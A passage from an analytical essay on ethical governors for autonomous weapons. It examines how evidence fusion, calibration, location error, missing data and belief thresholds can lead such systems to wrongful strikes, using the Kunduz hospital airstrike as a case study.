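Dempster's rule is the standard way to combine two sets of weights. Suppose the camera and the radar both give the truck 0.70 combatant, 0.05 noncombatant and 0.25 undecided. The rule multiplies every weight from the camera by every weight from the radar and assigns each product to whatever the two have in common. "Combatant" from the camera and "undecided" from the radar have "combatant" in common, so their product of 0.175 goes to "combatant". The totals are 0.84 for "combatant", 0.0275 for "noncombatant" and 0.0625 for "undecided". The remaining 0.07 comes from pairs in which one sensor indicates a combatant and the other a noncombatant. The rule discards this weight and divides the other totals by 0.93 so that they add up to 1, which raises belief in "combatant" from 0.70 to 0.90.

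This last step, called normalization, has drawn the most criticism. Lotfi Zadeh, the Berkeley computer scientist who invented fuzzy logic, attacked it in a review of Shafer's book (Zadeh 1984, *Reviews of Books*). He imagined a defence minister who asks a group of experts where in the country's waters a foreign submarine is hiding. Some answer that there is no submarine. Normalization amounts to ignoring these experts, and Zadeh warned that it "can lead to highly counterintuitive results".

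His best-known example, set out in R Project's *Zadeh Example*, involves two doctors. One gives a probability of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while the other gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes a tumour certain, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

For an armed drone, suppose the camera reports 0.99 for a bus and 0.01 for a rocket launcher, and the radar reports 0.99 for an ambulance and 0.01 for a rocket launcher. The products are:

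- bus and ambulance: 0.9801, in conflict
- bus and launcher: 0.0099, in conflict
- launcher and ambulance: 0.0099, in conflict
- launcher and launcher: 0.0001, in agreement

Suppose two sensors each give a 1% weight to a rocket launcher and a 99% weight to a civilian vehicle, but name different civilian vehicles. Dempster's rule discards the 0.9999 of the combined weight where the reports conflict and divides the remaining 0.0001 by itself. The governor then receives (rocket launcher, 1.0), which passes any threshold, although both sensors reported that the target was almost certainly civilian.

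Suppose instead that each sensor first reduces its report to "civilian" or "military", so that both report 0.99 civilian and 0.01 military. The weight in agreement is 0.9801 for civilian and 0.0001 for military, and after normalization the result is civilian at 0.9999. So whether the weapon may fire depends on how finely the software sorts vehicles before it combines the reports, and a programmer could make that choice without realising that it affects the use of lethal force.

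The coarse categories protect the bus, but they don't solve the problem in general. Suppose the camera reports a rocket launcher at 0.99 and the radar a tank at 0.99, and both leave 0.01 for a bus. With fine categories, Dempster's rule returns a bus with certainty, and the weapon does not engage what may be a lawful target. With coarse categories, the rule returns "military" at 0.9999. But at least one sensor must be badly wrong about the object, so the reports are a poor basis for near certainty, and the coarse categories hide the disagreement that was the only sign of the error.

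If an engineer starts with equal odds on bus, ambulance and launcher and treats each sensor's numbers as independent evidence, Bayes' rule also makes the launcher certain. This happens because the camera's report gives zero weight to an ambulance and the radar's gives zero to a bus, so each report rules out the vehicle given the most weight in the other. If each sensor instead gave 0.001 to the vehicle it now excludes, the combined weight for a launcher would fall from 1 to about 0.05. Assigning zero assumes that an error is impossible, and no real sensor can justify that assumption. Very small numbers are almost as harmful, because if each sensor gives one in a million to that vehicle, the launcher still gets 0.98.

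### Replies to Zadeh

In his 1976 book, Shafer had already limited the rule to beliefs based on "entirely distinct bodies of evidence", and required the list of possibilities to be detailed enough to show how these bodies of evidence bear on each other. According to *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013), Shafer "convincingly answered" Zadeh's criticisms in 1984. Zadeh wanted a stricter condition. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) imagine a table with a row for each individual case and a column for each source, where each entry lists what that source considers possible in that case. Two sources are combinable only if such a table could exist with overlapping entries in every row. The bus and ambulance reports fail this condition because the camera's column would contain "bus" in 99% of rows and nothing in the radar's column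 overlaps with "bus". Yen (2013) replied in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* with a different table model, in which Zadeh's condition does not limit the use of Dempster's rule.

An engineer can use the condition as a safety check without settling that argument. The check takes little computation, and it would have stopped the attack on the target identified with certainty as a launcher. It would also catch the one-in-a-million version, because only one row in a million in the radar's column would contain "bus", far too few to match the camera's 99%. But the check rejects too much. If neither sensor leaves any weight undecided, it blocks combining a 0.90 for "combatant" with a 0.95, although the two reports largely agree.

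The most common fix is discounting. The engineer estimates how often each sensor is unreliable, reduces all its weights by that fraction and assigns the difference to "undecided". With a discount of 5%, the camera reports 0.9405 for a bus, 0.0095 for a launcher and 0.05 undecided, and the radar reports the same figures with an ambulance in place of the bus. Dempster's rule now gives a belief of 0.96 that the vehicle is civilian and only 0.01 that it is a launcher. *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (2013) notes that a small discount makes a large difference in an example of Zadeh's type, and regards the conflict as a sign that the first estimate of reliability was wrong.

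Critics call it ad hoc to discount sources before combining their reports. Haenni defended Dempster's rule by discounting sources because they were in conflict. *DSmT*, a paper that proposes a rival theory, objects that the size of the discount is arbitrary, since it could as easily be 15% or 22%, and that two sources can conflict without being unreliable. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* also rejects the idea that discounting beforehand can solve every problem with the rule.

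The complaint that the discount is arbitrary has less force for the drone than for the doctors. The belief in a launcher is 0.015 with a 1% discount and about 0.009 with a discount of 15% or 22%. Any discount in this range blocks the attack, so the important thing is that it is not zero. Engineers can also measure how often a sensor fails on known vehicles, so its discount needn't be a guess. But the critics are right that a discount set before the mission doesn't respond to what happens during it. If the radar breaks halfway through, the system will still discount its weights by the old 5%.

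Other defenders change the rule. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) explains that the Belgian researcher Philippe Smets proposed skipping normalization because the truth may lie outside the list of possibilities. The conflicting 0.9999 then goes into a separate category, and belief in a launcher remains at 0.0001. R Project's page remodels Zadeh's example as a small network of linked statements. Dempster's rule then gives a realistic result, the same one as the disjunctive rule, which assumes only that at least one source is right. For the drone, the disjunctive rule puts 0.98 on "bus or ambulance" and 0.0001 on a launcher.

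*DSmT* points out that Smets's version stops responding to new reports once conflict is high. Weight in the conflict category stays there, so a drone that has once received two contradictory reports about a target could hardly ever reach certainty about it. This would be a serious fault in a medical system, but in a governor it produces missed engagements and no wrongful ones, and a designer could reasonably accept that or clear the record after a human check.

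Dezert, Tchamova and Han built an electronic circuit, the "Z-box", to combine two sources physically according to Zadeh's example, and report that the outcome contradicts Dempster's rule. But any such circuit has a particular relation between the two sources built into it, and a camera and a radar on a drone may be related differently. Shafer's later position seems more useful here. In his *Foreword* to a collection on the theory, he came to agree that people who manage uncertainty in artificial intelligence have to choose between methods, and ways of using them, case by case.

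This case suggests that a governor should receive the amount of conflict along with the score. Dempster's rule discarded 7% of the weight in the first truck example and 99.99% in the bus example, but Arkin's (p, λ) cannot represent this difference. A rule that blocks any attack when the sensors conflict by more than, say, 20% would block an attack in the examples of the certain launcher, the one-in-a-million version and the launcher mistaken for a tank, provided that the software measures conflict before it merges the fine categories. Somebody would also have to justify the 20% threshold.

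### Whether the score means what it claims

Whichever method produces λ, the threshold limits errors only if the score is calibrated. To test this, engineers run the whole system on vehicles whose identity they know, group the results by score and count how many in each group are military. Suppose 800 out of 1,000 vehicles with a score of 0.95 are military. Then one in five targets that only just reach a τ of 0.95 is a mistake, while the officer who chose the threshold expected one in twenty. If the pattern is stable, the software can replace 0.95 with 0.80 before sending the score to the governor, which puts these targets below the threshold.

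The engineers have to test the final combined score. Three camera alerts can each have a perfectly calibrated score and still produce a combined score of 0.993 for a group of people of whom only a third are combatants, because the error comes from the multiplication used to combine the scores.

High thresholds also need a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that at most one in a hundred targets that pass the threshold is a mistake, a tester needs 299 independent passing targets in a row without an error. Showing that at most one in a thousand is a mistake takes about 3,000. Images of the same few trucks from different angles would not count as independent, so an armed force that sets τ at 0.999 may never have tested whether the error rate is actually that low.

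A score that is calibrated on average can also hide differences between kinds of target. Suppose that half the vehicles scored 0.95 are armoured vehicles, for which the system is right 99% of the time, and half are ordinary trucks, for which it is right 91% of the time. The score is calibrated overall because the system is right 95% of the time. But among vehicles that pass the threshold, the system is wrong about trucks, which civilians also drive, nine times as often as about armoured vehicles.

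The more serious problem is that a system's calibration holds only for a particular environment. Suppose the developers tested the detector on a collection in which half the people were combatants, and 95% of the alerts scored 0.95 were correct. In the town with 2% combatants, the same software still gives every alert a score of 0.95, but only 28% of the alerts are correct. An engineer who knows both base rates can correct the score by dividing its odds of 19 to 1 by the old base-rate odds of 1 to 1, then multiplying by the new odds of 1 to 49.

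She can't do the same if the images themselves have changed, for instance because of snow, smoke or a kind of farm tool missing from the test collection. Image classifiers often give high scores even to pictures unlike their training images. Suppose that in the new conditions the detector flags 20% of noncombatants instead of 5%. The likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 4.75, and an alert should now score 0.83 where half the people are combatants and 0.09 in the town. The software still reports 0.95 because it doesn't detect that the error rate has changed. Adjusting τ doesn't help when the detector gives every alert the same score.

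To recalibrate, the engineers would need images from the new conditions and the true identities of the people in them. An army rarely has these at the start of a campaign, and after a strike the identities may be impossible to establish. Until then, the software can discount alerts from images that look unlike the test collection by moving part of their weight to "undecided". With a discount of 20%, an alert that would have scored 0.95 gives a belief of 0.76 and fails the threshold. This works only if the software detects the difference, which it can't do when a hoe looks exactly like a rifle.

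## Uncertain location, protected sites and missing information

A governor that has correctly identified soldiers must also check that they are inside the permitted zone and far enough from hospitals, cultural landmarks and other protected sites. In the prototype, the rules receive both facts as assertions on the blackboard, so the software has to turn an estimated position into a yes or no, as it does with a certainty score.

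### How a distance test hides the error

Errors in the drone's coordinates, the camera angle and the ground height all shift a truck's estimated location. An error of a thousandth of a radian (about 0.06 degrees) in the camera's direction moves the estimate 8 metres sideways at a range of 8 kilometres and 16 metres at 16 kilometres. Errors in ground height matter more at shallow viewing angles. If the camera looks down at 30 degrees and the ground is 10 metres higher than the map indicates, the estimate is off by 17 metres.

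The hospital's position is uncertain too. Somebody took it from a map or an aerial image, perhaps years ago, and may have entered a single point for a compound 150 metres across. If that point marks the centre, the nearest ward could be 75 metres closer to the truck than the governor calculates.

Engineers describe the size of a random error by its standard deviation; about two thirds of errors are smaller than this. When independent errors add up, the standard deviation of the total is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. With standard deviations of 3 metres for the drone's position, 8 for the camera's direction and 5 for the hospital's position, the total is √(9 + 64 + 25), or about 10 metres.

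Suppose a rule forbids attacks within 200 metres of a hospital, and a truck's measured distance from the hospital is 210 metres. A program that only compares the two numbers reports "not near". But if the measurement is more than 10 metres too long, the truck is inside the forbidden radius. If measurement errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 metres, the chance of this is about 16%. To keep that chance to 1%, the governor should require a measured distance of at least about 223 metres, which gives a margin of 2.33 standard deviations.

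| Standard deviation of the error | Chance that a target measured at 210 m is inside 200 m | Measured distance needed to hold the chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2% | 212 m |
| 10 m | 16% | 223 m |
| 20 m | 31% | 247 m |
| 50 m | 42% | 316 m |

The simple test gives the same answer in all four rows. The 1% also covers only this one rule, and a weapon that checks several rules has a higher chance of breaking at least one.

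For the permitted zone, the margin runs inward, so a target has to be at least 23 metres inside the boundary. An engineer could implement both margins by shrinking the zone and enlarging the area around each hospital. In a town, this can leave very little permitted area. A permitted strip 40 metres wide disappears because the margins on its two sides overlap.

A margin works only for errors that have a known spread. Averaging many measurements reduces random error, but if the list places the hospital 30 metres too far north, every measurement will include that error. If the staff moved their patients to a school last week, the governor may measure the distance to the old building correctly to the metre, but no reasonable margin will protect the school.

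### A hospital that the governor has not found

The prototype's rule on cultural sites is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", and it forbids an attack only if both terms are true. If the landmark appears in neither the sensor data nor the mission data, the evidence generator has no data from which to assert the second term, and the prohibition never applies. Arkin's group did not explain how the interpreter treats a missing assertion, but their examples from the cemetery scenario are all positive statements, so a missing one presumably counts as false.

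Missing evidence therefore has opposite effects in different parts of the governor. The weapon holds fire unless the software can establish that the target is a combatant and that an order covers it, but it may fire when the software can't establish that a hospital is nearby.

Using one threshold for every class is dangerous. Suppose a building next to the truck scores 0.30 for "hospital". If τ is 0.90, the governor ignores it, although nearly one in three such buildings is a hospital if the score is calibrated. A cautious designer needs a high τ for "combatant" and a low one for "protected site", perhaps 0.99 and 0.05. Arkin's notation allows a separate threshold for each class, but under his formula anything that scores below τ produces "no response". The robot then holds fire on a possible combatant, but it acts as if a possible hospital weren't there.

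The low threshold would cause frequent false alerts in a town. Suppose there are 50 ordinary buildings within 200 metres of the target, and each has a 5% chance of triggering a false hospital alert. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alert is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, so the weapon would rarely fire there. A higher threshold, at which only one ordinary building in a thousand triggers a false alert, would cut this chance to 5% but miss more hospitals.

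A low threshold does not protect a hospital that the detector doesn't score at all. Failing to detect a hospital is stronger evidence that none is there when the detector was more likely to find one. Suppose there is a 5% chance, before the drone looks, that an unlisted hospital is within 200 metres, and ignore false alerts. If the detector finds 90% of hospitals by day, a search that finds none reduces the chance to about 0.5%. If it finds only 10% at night, the chance is still about 4.5%. If the lens is covered, the chance stays at 5%. The blackboard contains no assertion about a hospital in any of these cases, so it is the same in all three.

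Arkin's design includes a closed-world rule that bars lethal force in any situation the constraints do not cover. The name comes from logic programming, where a program that makes the closed-world assumption treats every statement it can't prove as false. This is cautious when the statement is "the robot has permission to fire", but dangerous when it is "there is a hospital nearby", because an undetected hospital is treated as absent. If a robot with orders to destroy convoys finds one beside a hospital it hasn't detected, the closed-world rule doesn't prevent the strike, because the orders cover the convoy and no prohibition appears to apply.

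An engineer could fix this by making the hospital rule forbid an attack unless the governor had established "target clear of hospitals". The prototype may already treat permitted zones this way, since it posts the assertion that the target is inside the zone and forbids attacks outside it. If so, a missing assertion about the zone would stop the attack. To post "clear of hospitals", the governor would need an up-to-date list of hospitals and a good enough view to find an unlisted one. If the rule allowed at most a 1% remaining chance that a hospital was there, the drone in the example could attack by day but not at night.

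### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

A US gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after a location error led people to mistake it for the intended target. People made all the decisions, without an ethical governor, but United States Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) gives an unusually detailed account of how they formed a false belief about the target.

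The Taliban had seized the city a few days earlier. Afghan troops planned to clear a compound belonging to the National Directorate of Security, the country's intelligence service, and the American ground commander believed the Taliban held it. He had the correct coordinates passed to the gunship, an AC-130U. But the aircraft had moved away from the city to avoid a threat from the ground. It was orbiting 8 miles out, according to Connecticut Public (2015), and its sensors were less accurate from there. When the crew entered the coordinates, the camera pointed at an open field 329 metres west of the compound.

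The camera operator searched the area and found a large complex about 300 metres from the field. The fire control officer then set the system's target location to this complex because it was "most likely what it is". The complex was a trauma centre run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF).

From then on, the crew treated reports about one compound as evidence about another. They told the controller on the ground that they saw nine men. He couldn't see either compound, but he replied that the Taliban controlled the place, so the nine were hostile. In a governor's terms, "combatant" was a label for a location, and the crew applied it to whoever was standing outside the hospital. They watched the hospital for 68 minutes before firing, and watching longer could not have corrected the label.

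The crew came close to finding the mistake. When the aircraft moved back over the city, the camera operator entered the coordinates again, and this time the camera pointed at the right compound. He told the others and asked for confirmation before anyone declared people hostile. The navigator answered "Copy", but then told the controller that the coordinates had led to an open field and asked for a better description.

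The answer was an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The investigators noted that this description matched a typical Afghan urban area, so most of it had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The gate's position was more specific, but it favoured the wrong compound, because the hospital had a covered gate on the north side and the crew could see only a south gate at the real target. One of those involved later wrote that "we knew with 100% certainty" which compound was the objective. General Joseph Votel said, as reported in KPBS's *Pentagon Report Says Airstrike On Afghan Hospital Wasn't A War Crime* (2016), that the number and positions of people at the hospital closely matched what the ground commander was describing at the intended target.

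The gunship fired 211 rounds in half an hour. The investigators counted at least 30 dead, and MSF later put the toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

US Central Command (CENTCOM) had listed the MSF hospital in Kunduz as a protected site for almost a year before the airstrike. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* confirms that the coordinates in its No Strike List were correct but that the crew had no ready access to the database. The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early without charts of protected sites. An officer emailed the hospital's location to the aircraft, but the email never arrived because a communications system on board had failed. The crew radioed the target's coordinates to headquarters less than a minute before firing the first round, but nobody acknowledged the message.

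A governor with the list on board could have blocked this attack if it had tested the point at which the guns were aiming. Testing the coordinates in the order would not have been enough, because the intended target was about 400 metres from the hospital and would have passed a 200-metre rule. The governor should also compare the aim point with the ordered coordinates, because a 400-metre gap is a reason to stop even if there is no hospital on the map. It would also need to recalculate its location error during the flight. A standard deviation of 10 metres might be right directly overhead, but it would have been badly wrong in the distant orbit, where the sensors missed by more than 300 metres.

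Without the list, a governor that followed the prototype's logic would have had no assertion about a hospital and so no grounds to block the strike, while one that had to prove the target was clear of hospitals would have held fire. CENTCOM (2016) reports that aircraft systems now carry the No Strike List before take-off. This removes the dependence on a working radio link, but the list will still lack any hospital that opened after it was compiled.

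### Weapons that look only for signs of protection

Some researchers would drop most of the governor and keep only the search for protected people and places. *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (Galliott and Scholz, 2018) proposes a "minimally-just" weapon. People choose the target in the usual way, and the weapon carries software that checks for signals of surrender, protected sites and protective emblems such as the red cross. If the software finds one that the planners did not expect, the weapon follows a fail-safe instruction instead of its original order. The paper also suggests loading the locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites into the weapon.

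Galliott and Scholz contrast this with Arkin's governor, which they call the most advanced attempt at a "maximally-just" system. Arkin's software has to reason about everything that makes an attack permissible, including proportionality and the rules of engagement, whereas theirs has to recognise a short list of things that make an attack impermissible. They argue that their approach leaves less room for fatal errors of interpretation and that much of the technology for it already exists.

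The effects of the software's errors are a good argument for their design. If the software misses a red cross, the missile does what it would have done without the software, and if it detects a cross that isn't there, it causes a missed engagement. The designer can therefore set a low threshold for signs of protection without making the weapon more likely to kill the wrong people. Suppose that 20 out of 10,000 ordered attacks would hit protected sites, and that the software recognises 90% of these but raises a false alarm in 1% of lawful attacks. It would prevent 18 wrongful engagements and abort about 100 lawful ones.

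The argument has two weak points. A missile that aborts has to come down somewhere, so the fail-safe instruction works only if there is a safe place to send it. Planners may also check targets less carefully if they expect the missile to check for them. Galliott and Scholz warn that people who rely on more complex systems may lose some of their skill at making moral decisions, and a milder form of this problem could affect their own proposal.

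Galliott and Scholz report no test of such a weapon. The only figures they give come from other researchers' experiments on traffic signs. In one, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues altered stop signs with markings that looked like ordinary wear, and an image classifier took every one for a 45-mph speed sign. In the other, Jiajun Lu and colleagues showed such signs to a detector, which recognised them as stop signs every time. Galliott and Scholz say the results differ because the classifier received images already cropped around the sign, while a detector has to find the sign in the whole scene from changing distances and angles, as a weapon would. They admit that further research is necessary. The detector's perfect result on road signs is weak evidence that a weapon would recognise a faded cross on a roof, especially at night.

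An obvious objection is that soldiers could paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, which the law of war forbids, and that armed forces could expose it by checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross. They also limit the software to *unexpected* signs. If the planners have seen the cross and concluded that it is false, the weapon carries out the attack. This prevents an enemy from permanently protecting a target by painting a cross on it, but it leaves the decision to the planners, whose mistakes the software is supposed to catch.

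An enemy could also jam or damage the weapon's sensors. Galliott and Scholz answer that a humanitarian object wouldn't defend itself this way, so the protective function isn't needed. Their argument is unconvincing in a town, where the jammer may belong to soldiers in the next street while the missile is heading for a clinic. A safer design would abort the strike when the sensors are jammed or damaged, although the enemy could then stop every such missile with a jammer.

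Missing signs are a bigger problem than false ones. In Kunduz, CENTCOM found that the hospital had no internationally recognised emblem that the crew could readily see at night. MSF staff had put two of the charity's own flags on the roof the previous afternoon. Software that searched for a red cross would probably have found nothing and let the attack continue. The stored list of locations, the less ambitious of the proposal's two parts, would have stopped it.

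One answer is to make the emblem easier for machines to find. *A next generation protective emblem* proposes a sign that works across several frequencies, with a signal that is encrypted and authenticated to prevent misuse. This would make it much harder to fake than a painted cross. But a hospital may never receive the equipment, or may lose power during the fighting, so a governor still couldn't treat a missing signal as evidence that a building is unprotected.

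## What is lost when probabilities become yes-or-no facts

If the threshold τ is 0.95, a governor's rules treat scores of 0.951 and 0.999 alike, although a calibrated system is wrong 49 times as often at the lower score. They also treat 0.949 and 0.951 as opposites, although the evidence behind them is practically the same. Some cutoff is unavoidable, because a weapon either fires or doesn't. But Arkin's governor converts each statement's score to a yes or no separately, before it applies any rule, so it never calculates how likely it is that the attack as a whole is permitted.

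### Three statements at 0.95

Suppose an attack on a truck requires three statements to be true: the people in the truck are combatants, the truck is inside the permitted zone, and it is far enough from any hospital. Each statement has a probability of 0.95, which meets the threshold τ of 0.95, so the weapon fires.

The attack is permitted only if all three statements are true. If the errors are independent, the probability of that is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.857. Otherwise it depends on how much the errors overlap. If every error comes from a single fault that makes all three statements false, such as a camera locked on to the wrong truck, the joint probability is 0.95. If no two statements are ever false together, the three 5% chances add up to 15% and the joint probability is 0.85. If the perception system had scored "combatants, in the zone and clear of hospitals" as one statement, the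 governor would have rejected it unless the errors overlapped completely.

| Statements needed, each at 0.95 | Lowest possible joint probability | Joint probability if independent | Score each one needs to guarantee 0.95 jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.975 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.983 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.995 |

A decision to fire under Arkin's algorithm depends on about six statements, so an officer who sets every threshold τ to 0.95 may be accepting a 30% chance that the attack breaks some rule. Not every breach is a wrongful engagement. If the truck is full of soldiers but ten metres outside the zone, the attack violates an order but still kills its intended targets.

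The result also depends on how a programmer words the rules. If the rules require the single assertion "enemy convoy", which scores 0.86 and falls below the threshold, the weapon holds fire. If another programmer splits the assertion into "several vehicles", "travelling together" and "enemy", each may score 0.95 and pass, so the weapon fires on the same evidence.

Rounding goes wrong in the other direction when a rule needs only one of several statements to be true. Suppose a vehicle is a tank with probability 0.60 and a rocket launcher with probability 0.39, and the orders cover both. Neither assertion passes a threshold of 0.95, so the governor finds no obligation to attack, although an order is 99% likely to cover the vehicle. The result is only a missed engagement, but the same mistake is dangerous with prohibitions. A building that scores 0.30 for "hospital", 0.30 for "school" and 0.30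 for "place of worship" is 90% likely to be protected, but a governor with τ at 0.50 for each class would post none of the three assertions and so would find no prohibition on attacking it.

### Belief as high probability

Philosophers have argued about this kind of rounding since the 1960s, because people also seem to turn degrees of confidence into plain beliefs. On the simplest account, believing something means giving it a probability at or above some threshold. Richard Foley named this the Lockean thesis, after remarks by John Locke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* distinguishes a strong version, with one threshold for every rational person in every situation, from a weak version, with a threshold that may change with the context. Arkin's governor goes further than the weak version, since it can use different thresholds for different classes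 at the same time.

A rival account counts a claim as believed only if its probability is 1. A governor built on it would never let the robot fire, because no sensor gives certainty. If a governor instead rounded a passing score up to 1 and kept updating, Bayes' rule could never lower it again, so a truck that had once passed the threshold would stay classified as a military target whatever the camera showed afterwards. Arkin's prototype avoids this by recomputing its assertions in every cycle.

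A governor that stored its assertions and reasoned from them could reach unsafe conclusions even without rounding probabilities up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a question about which of two colleagues owns a Ford, and the same numbers can be applied to a vehicle seen from a drone. Suppose the vehicle is a tank with probability 0.6, a rocket launcher with probability 0.3 and a bus with probability 0.1. With τ at 0.9, "military" passes. A better image then rules out the tank. Updating the original probabilities gives the launcher 0.75 and the bus 0.25, so "military" now fails. But a program that had kept only the fact "this is a military vehicle, either a tank or a launcher" would validly conclude that it was a launcher and fire, despite a one in four chance that it was a bus.

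### The lottery

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox (1961) shows that no threshold below certainty removes the conjunction problem. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Someone who believes anything that is at least 99% probable therefore believes of each ticket that it will lose. If she also accepts everything that follows from her beliefs, she believes that every ticket will lose, although she knows that one will win. A large enough lottery produces the same result for any higher threshold below certainty.

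A governor that applies a threshold to each building separately can miss a large combined risk. Suppose intelligence correctly reports that the enemy has put a field hospital in one of 50 buildings, but doesn't identify which one. Each building has a 2% chance of being the hospital. Even with a very cautious τ of 0.05 for protected sites, none of them qualifies, so the governor treats all 50 as ordinary buildings. A bomb that damages ten of them has a 20% chance of hitting the hospital, but no prohibition applies.

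Kyburg concluded that a rational person need not believe the conjunction of the things she believes. By the same reasoning, a rule-checker may accept "combatants", "in the zone" and "clear of hospitals" individually, for example to decide where to point the camera next, but it has to score their combination separately and should not treat it as established just because each part was accepted.

Other philosophers tried to keep the threshold and add exceptions for cases that resemble lotteries. Igor Douven, for example, excluded any statement that belongs to a set whose members undermine one another, as the statements about losing tickets do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a type of example that Kevin Korb published in 1992 defeats proposals of this kind. The example can start with any statement that is above the threshold but not certain, such as "this truck carries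 soldiers". For each ticket in some large lottery, the statement "either this truck does not carry soldiers or this ticket will lose" is at least as probable as the ticket's losing, so it passes the threshold too. Together with the statement about the truck, these statements imply that every ticket will lose. The statement about the truck therefore also belongs to a self-undermining set, so the exception forbids believing it, and a weapon programmed to follow the exception literally would never fire.

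Thresholds also face the problem of merely statistical evidence, which Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* lists beside the lottery and preface paradoxes. Suppose a bus hits a parked car at night. In one version, the blue company runs 90% of the buses in the area. In the other, two companies run equal numbers, and an eyewitness who is right 90% of the time says the bus was blue. The probability that the bus was blue is 0.9 either way, but courts will not convict on the first kind of evidence alone. Lara Buchak argues from such cases that whether a high probability amounts to belief depends on the kind of evidence behind it. Arkin's λ does not record the kind of evidence. The rules therefore treat a man who scores 0.95 mainly because most men on his road are fighters the same as a man with that score who was filmed firing a rifle. To treat them differently, a governor would need to record separately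 how much of the score came from the base rate.

### The preface

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, describes an author who believes every statement in his new book. Readers found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes that this one contains at least one false statement. He knows these beliefs can't all be true, but each of them is rational.

Mission planners are in the author's position when they load a map. Suppose a database contains 2,000 entries on buildings, boundaries and protected sites, and each is correct with probability 0.999. If the errors are independent, there is an 86% chance that at least one entry is wrong. The planners have good reason to rely on any given entry while still expecting an error somewhere, but the governor receives all 2,000 entries as facts, with no indication that any might be wrong.

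Makinson's tentative solution is that each belief in the collection may be rational although the collection as a whole is not. He admits that this has a "perhaps unwelcome implication": the author must change his beliefs if he wants a rational set. A governor's designer, unlike the author, can leave the entries as they are and attach an error rate to them. An attack that relies on ten entries then carries ten times the risk of one that relies on a single entry, or slightly less if the errors can coincide.

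Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, similarly concludes that the rule for joining two conclusions into one is unreliable under uncertainty, then partly rehabilitates it as a "lossy" rule. The possible loss is limited, because the chance that a combined conclusion is false is at most the sum of the chances that its parts are false. A rule-checker that kept a running total of these chances could still use ordinary logic and stop when the total became too high.

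Makinson also asks when someone may reasonably keep inconsistent beliefs. Engineers need an answer too, because databases from different offices contradict each other. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, including "this attack is permitted". Arkin's interpreter only matches assertions to the terms in each rule, so a contradiction elsewhere on the blackboard would not unlock the weapon, but it would not raise an alarm either.

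### Stably high probability

Hannes Leitgeb's proposal keeps both a threshold and the freedom to combine beliefs. His theory requires a belief's probability to be high and to stay high when the believer supposes anything compatible with what she believes. *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability*, a set of slides on the theory, defines the underlying property of stability. A statement X is stable at level r if its probability is greater than r given any possible statement Y compatible with X.

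In the example of the tank, the launcher and the bus, "military" has a probability of 0.9. Supposing that the vehicle is not a tank reduces this to 0.75, and no other supposition compatible with "military" reduces it further. "Military" is therefore stable at a level of one half but not at 0.9. For it to be stable at 0.9 with the launcher's probability still at 0.3, the bus's probability would have to be below about 0.033. If a governor required this, the probability of a military target would stay above 0.9 even if the tank were later ruled out.

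Leitgeb proved that if a person's beliefs satisfy his condition and she does not believe a contradiction, her beliefs are consistent and she may freely combine them. The threshold then equals the probability of her strongest belief, the one that implies all the others. If a governor accepts all three statements, each with a probability of 0.95 and independent errors, its threshold is therefore 0.857. If the commander wants a threshold of 0.95, the probability that all three statements are true must be at least 0.95.

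The theory also handles the street example well. It doesn't let the governor treat building 17 as clear of the hospital, because learning that the hospital was in either building 17 or building 18 would lower the probability that building 17 was clear to one half. The same reasoning applies to the other 49 buildings.

This caution can go too far. In an example by Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin, a doctor gives her patient a probability of 1/2 of living exactly one month, 1/4 of living exactly two, 1/8 of living exactly three, and so on. She is more than 99.9% sure that he will die within the year, but under Leitgeb's condition she cannot believe this, or anything else of substance about how long he will live. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that the theory may be too sceptical for real life.

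This scepticism would arise whenever a governor measured a distance. Suppose a truck's measured distance from a hospital is 250 metres, the error has a standard deviation of 10 metres, and the rule forbids attacks within 200 metres. The chance that the truck is too close is about three in ten million. But if the governor divides distances into one-metre steps, it must also consider the case where the truck is less than 201 metres away. In that case, the probability that the truck is more than 200 metres away is only 40%, so the statement "the truck is more than 200 metres away" is not stable even at a threshold of one half. If the governor distinguishes only "within 200 metres" and "beyond 200 metres", the statement is stable and the weapon may fire. Whether the weapon can fire would again depend on how a programmer chose the categories, which makes the theory a poor template for code. Its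 requirement that all the accepted statements be probable together is worth keeping, but a governor can meet it more directly.

### What a proof about the program proves

A large benefit of clear yes-or-no rules is that engineers can prove things about them. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues did this for ETHAN, a program that makes ethical choices for a simulated unmanned aircraft in exceptional circumstances. As Dennis and Fisher describe it, a planning system proposes several courses of action and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as not colliding with people or following the Rules of the Air. ETHAN then selects a plan using an ethical policy for the situation, which ranks the violations by seriousness.

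The team used model checking, in which software explores every state that a program can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated property. One property they verified was that ETHAN selects a plan that violates a principle only if all the other available plans are worse. Written semi-formally, with □ for "in every state the program can reach", it has this form:

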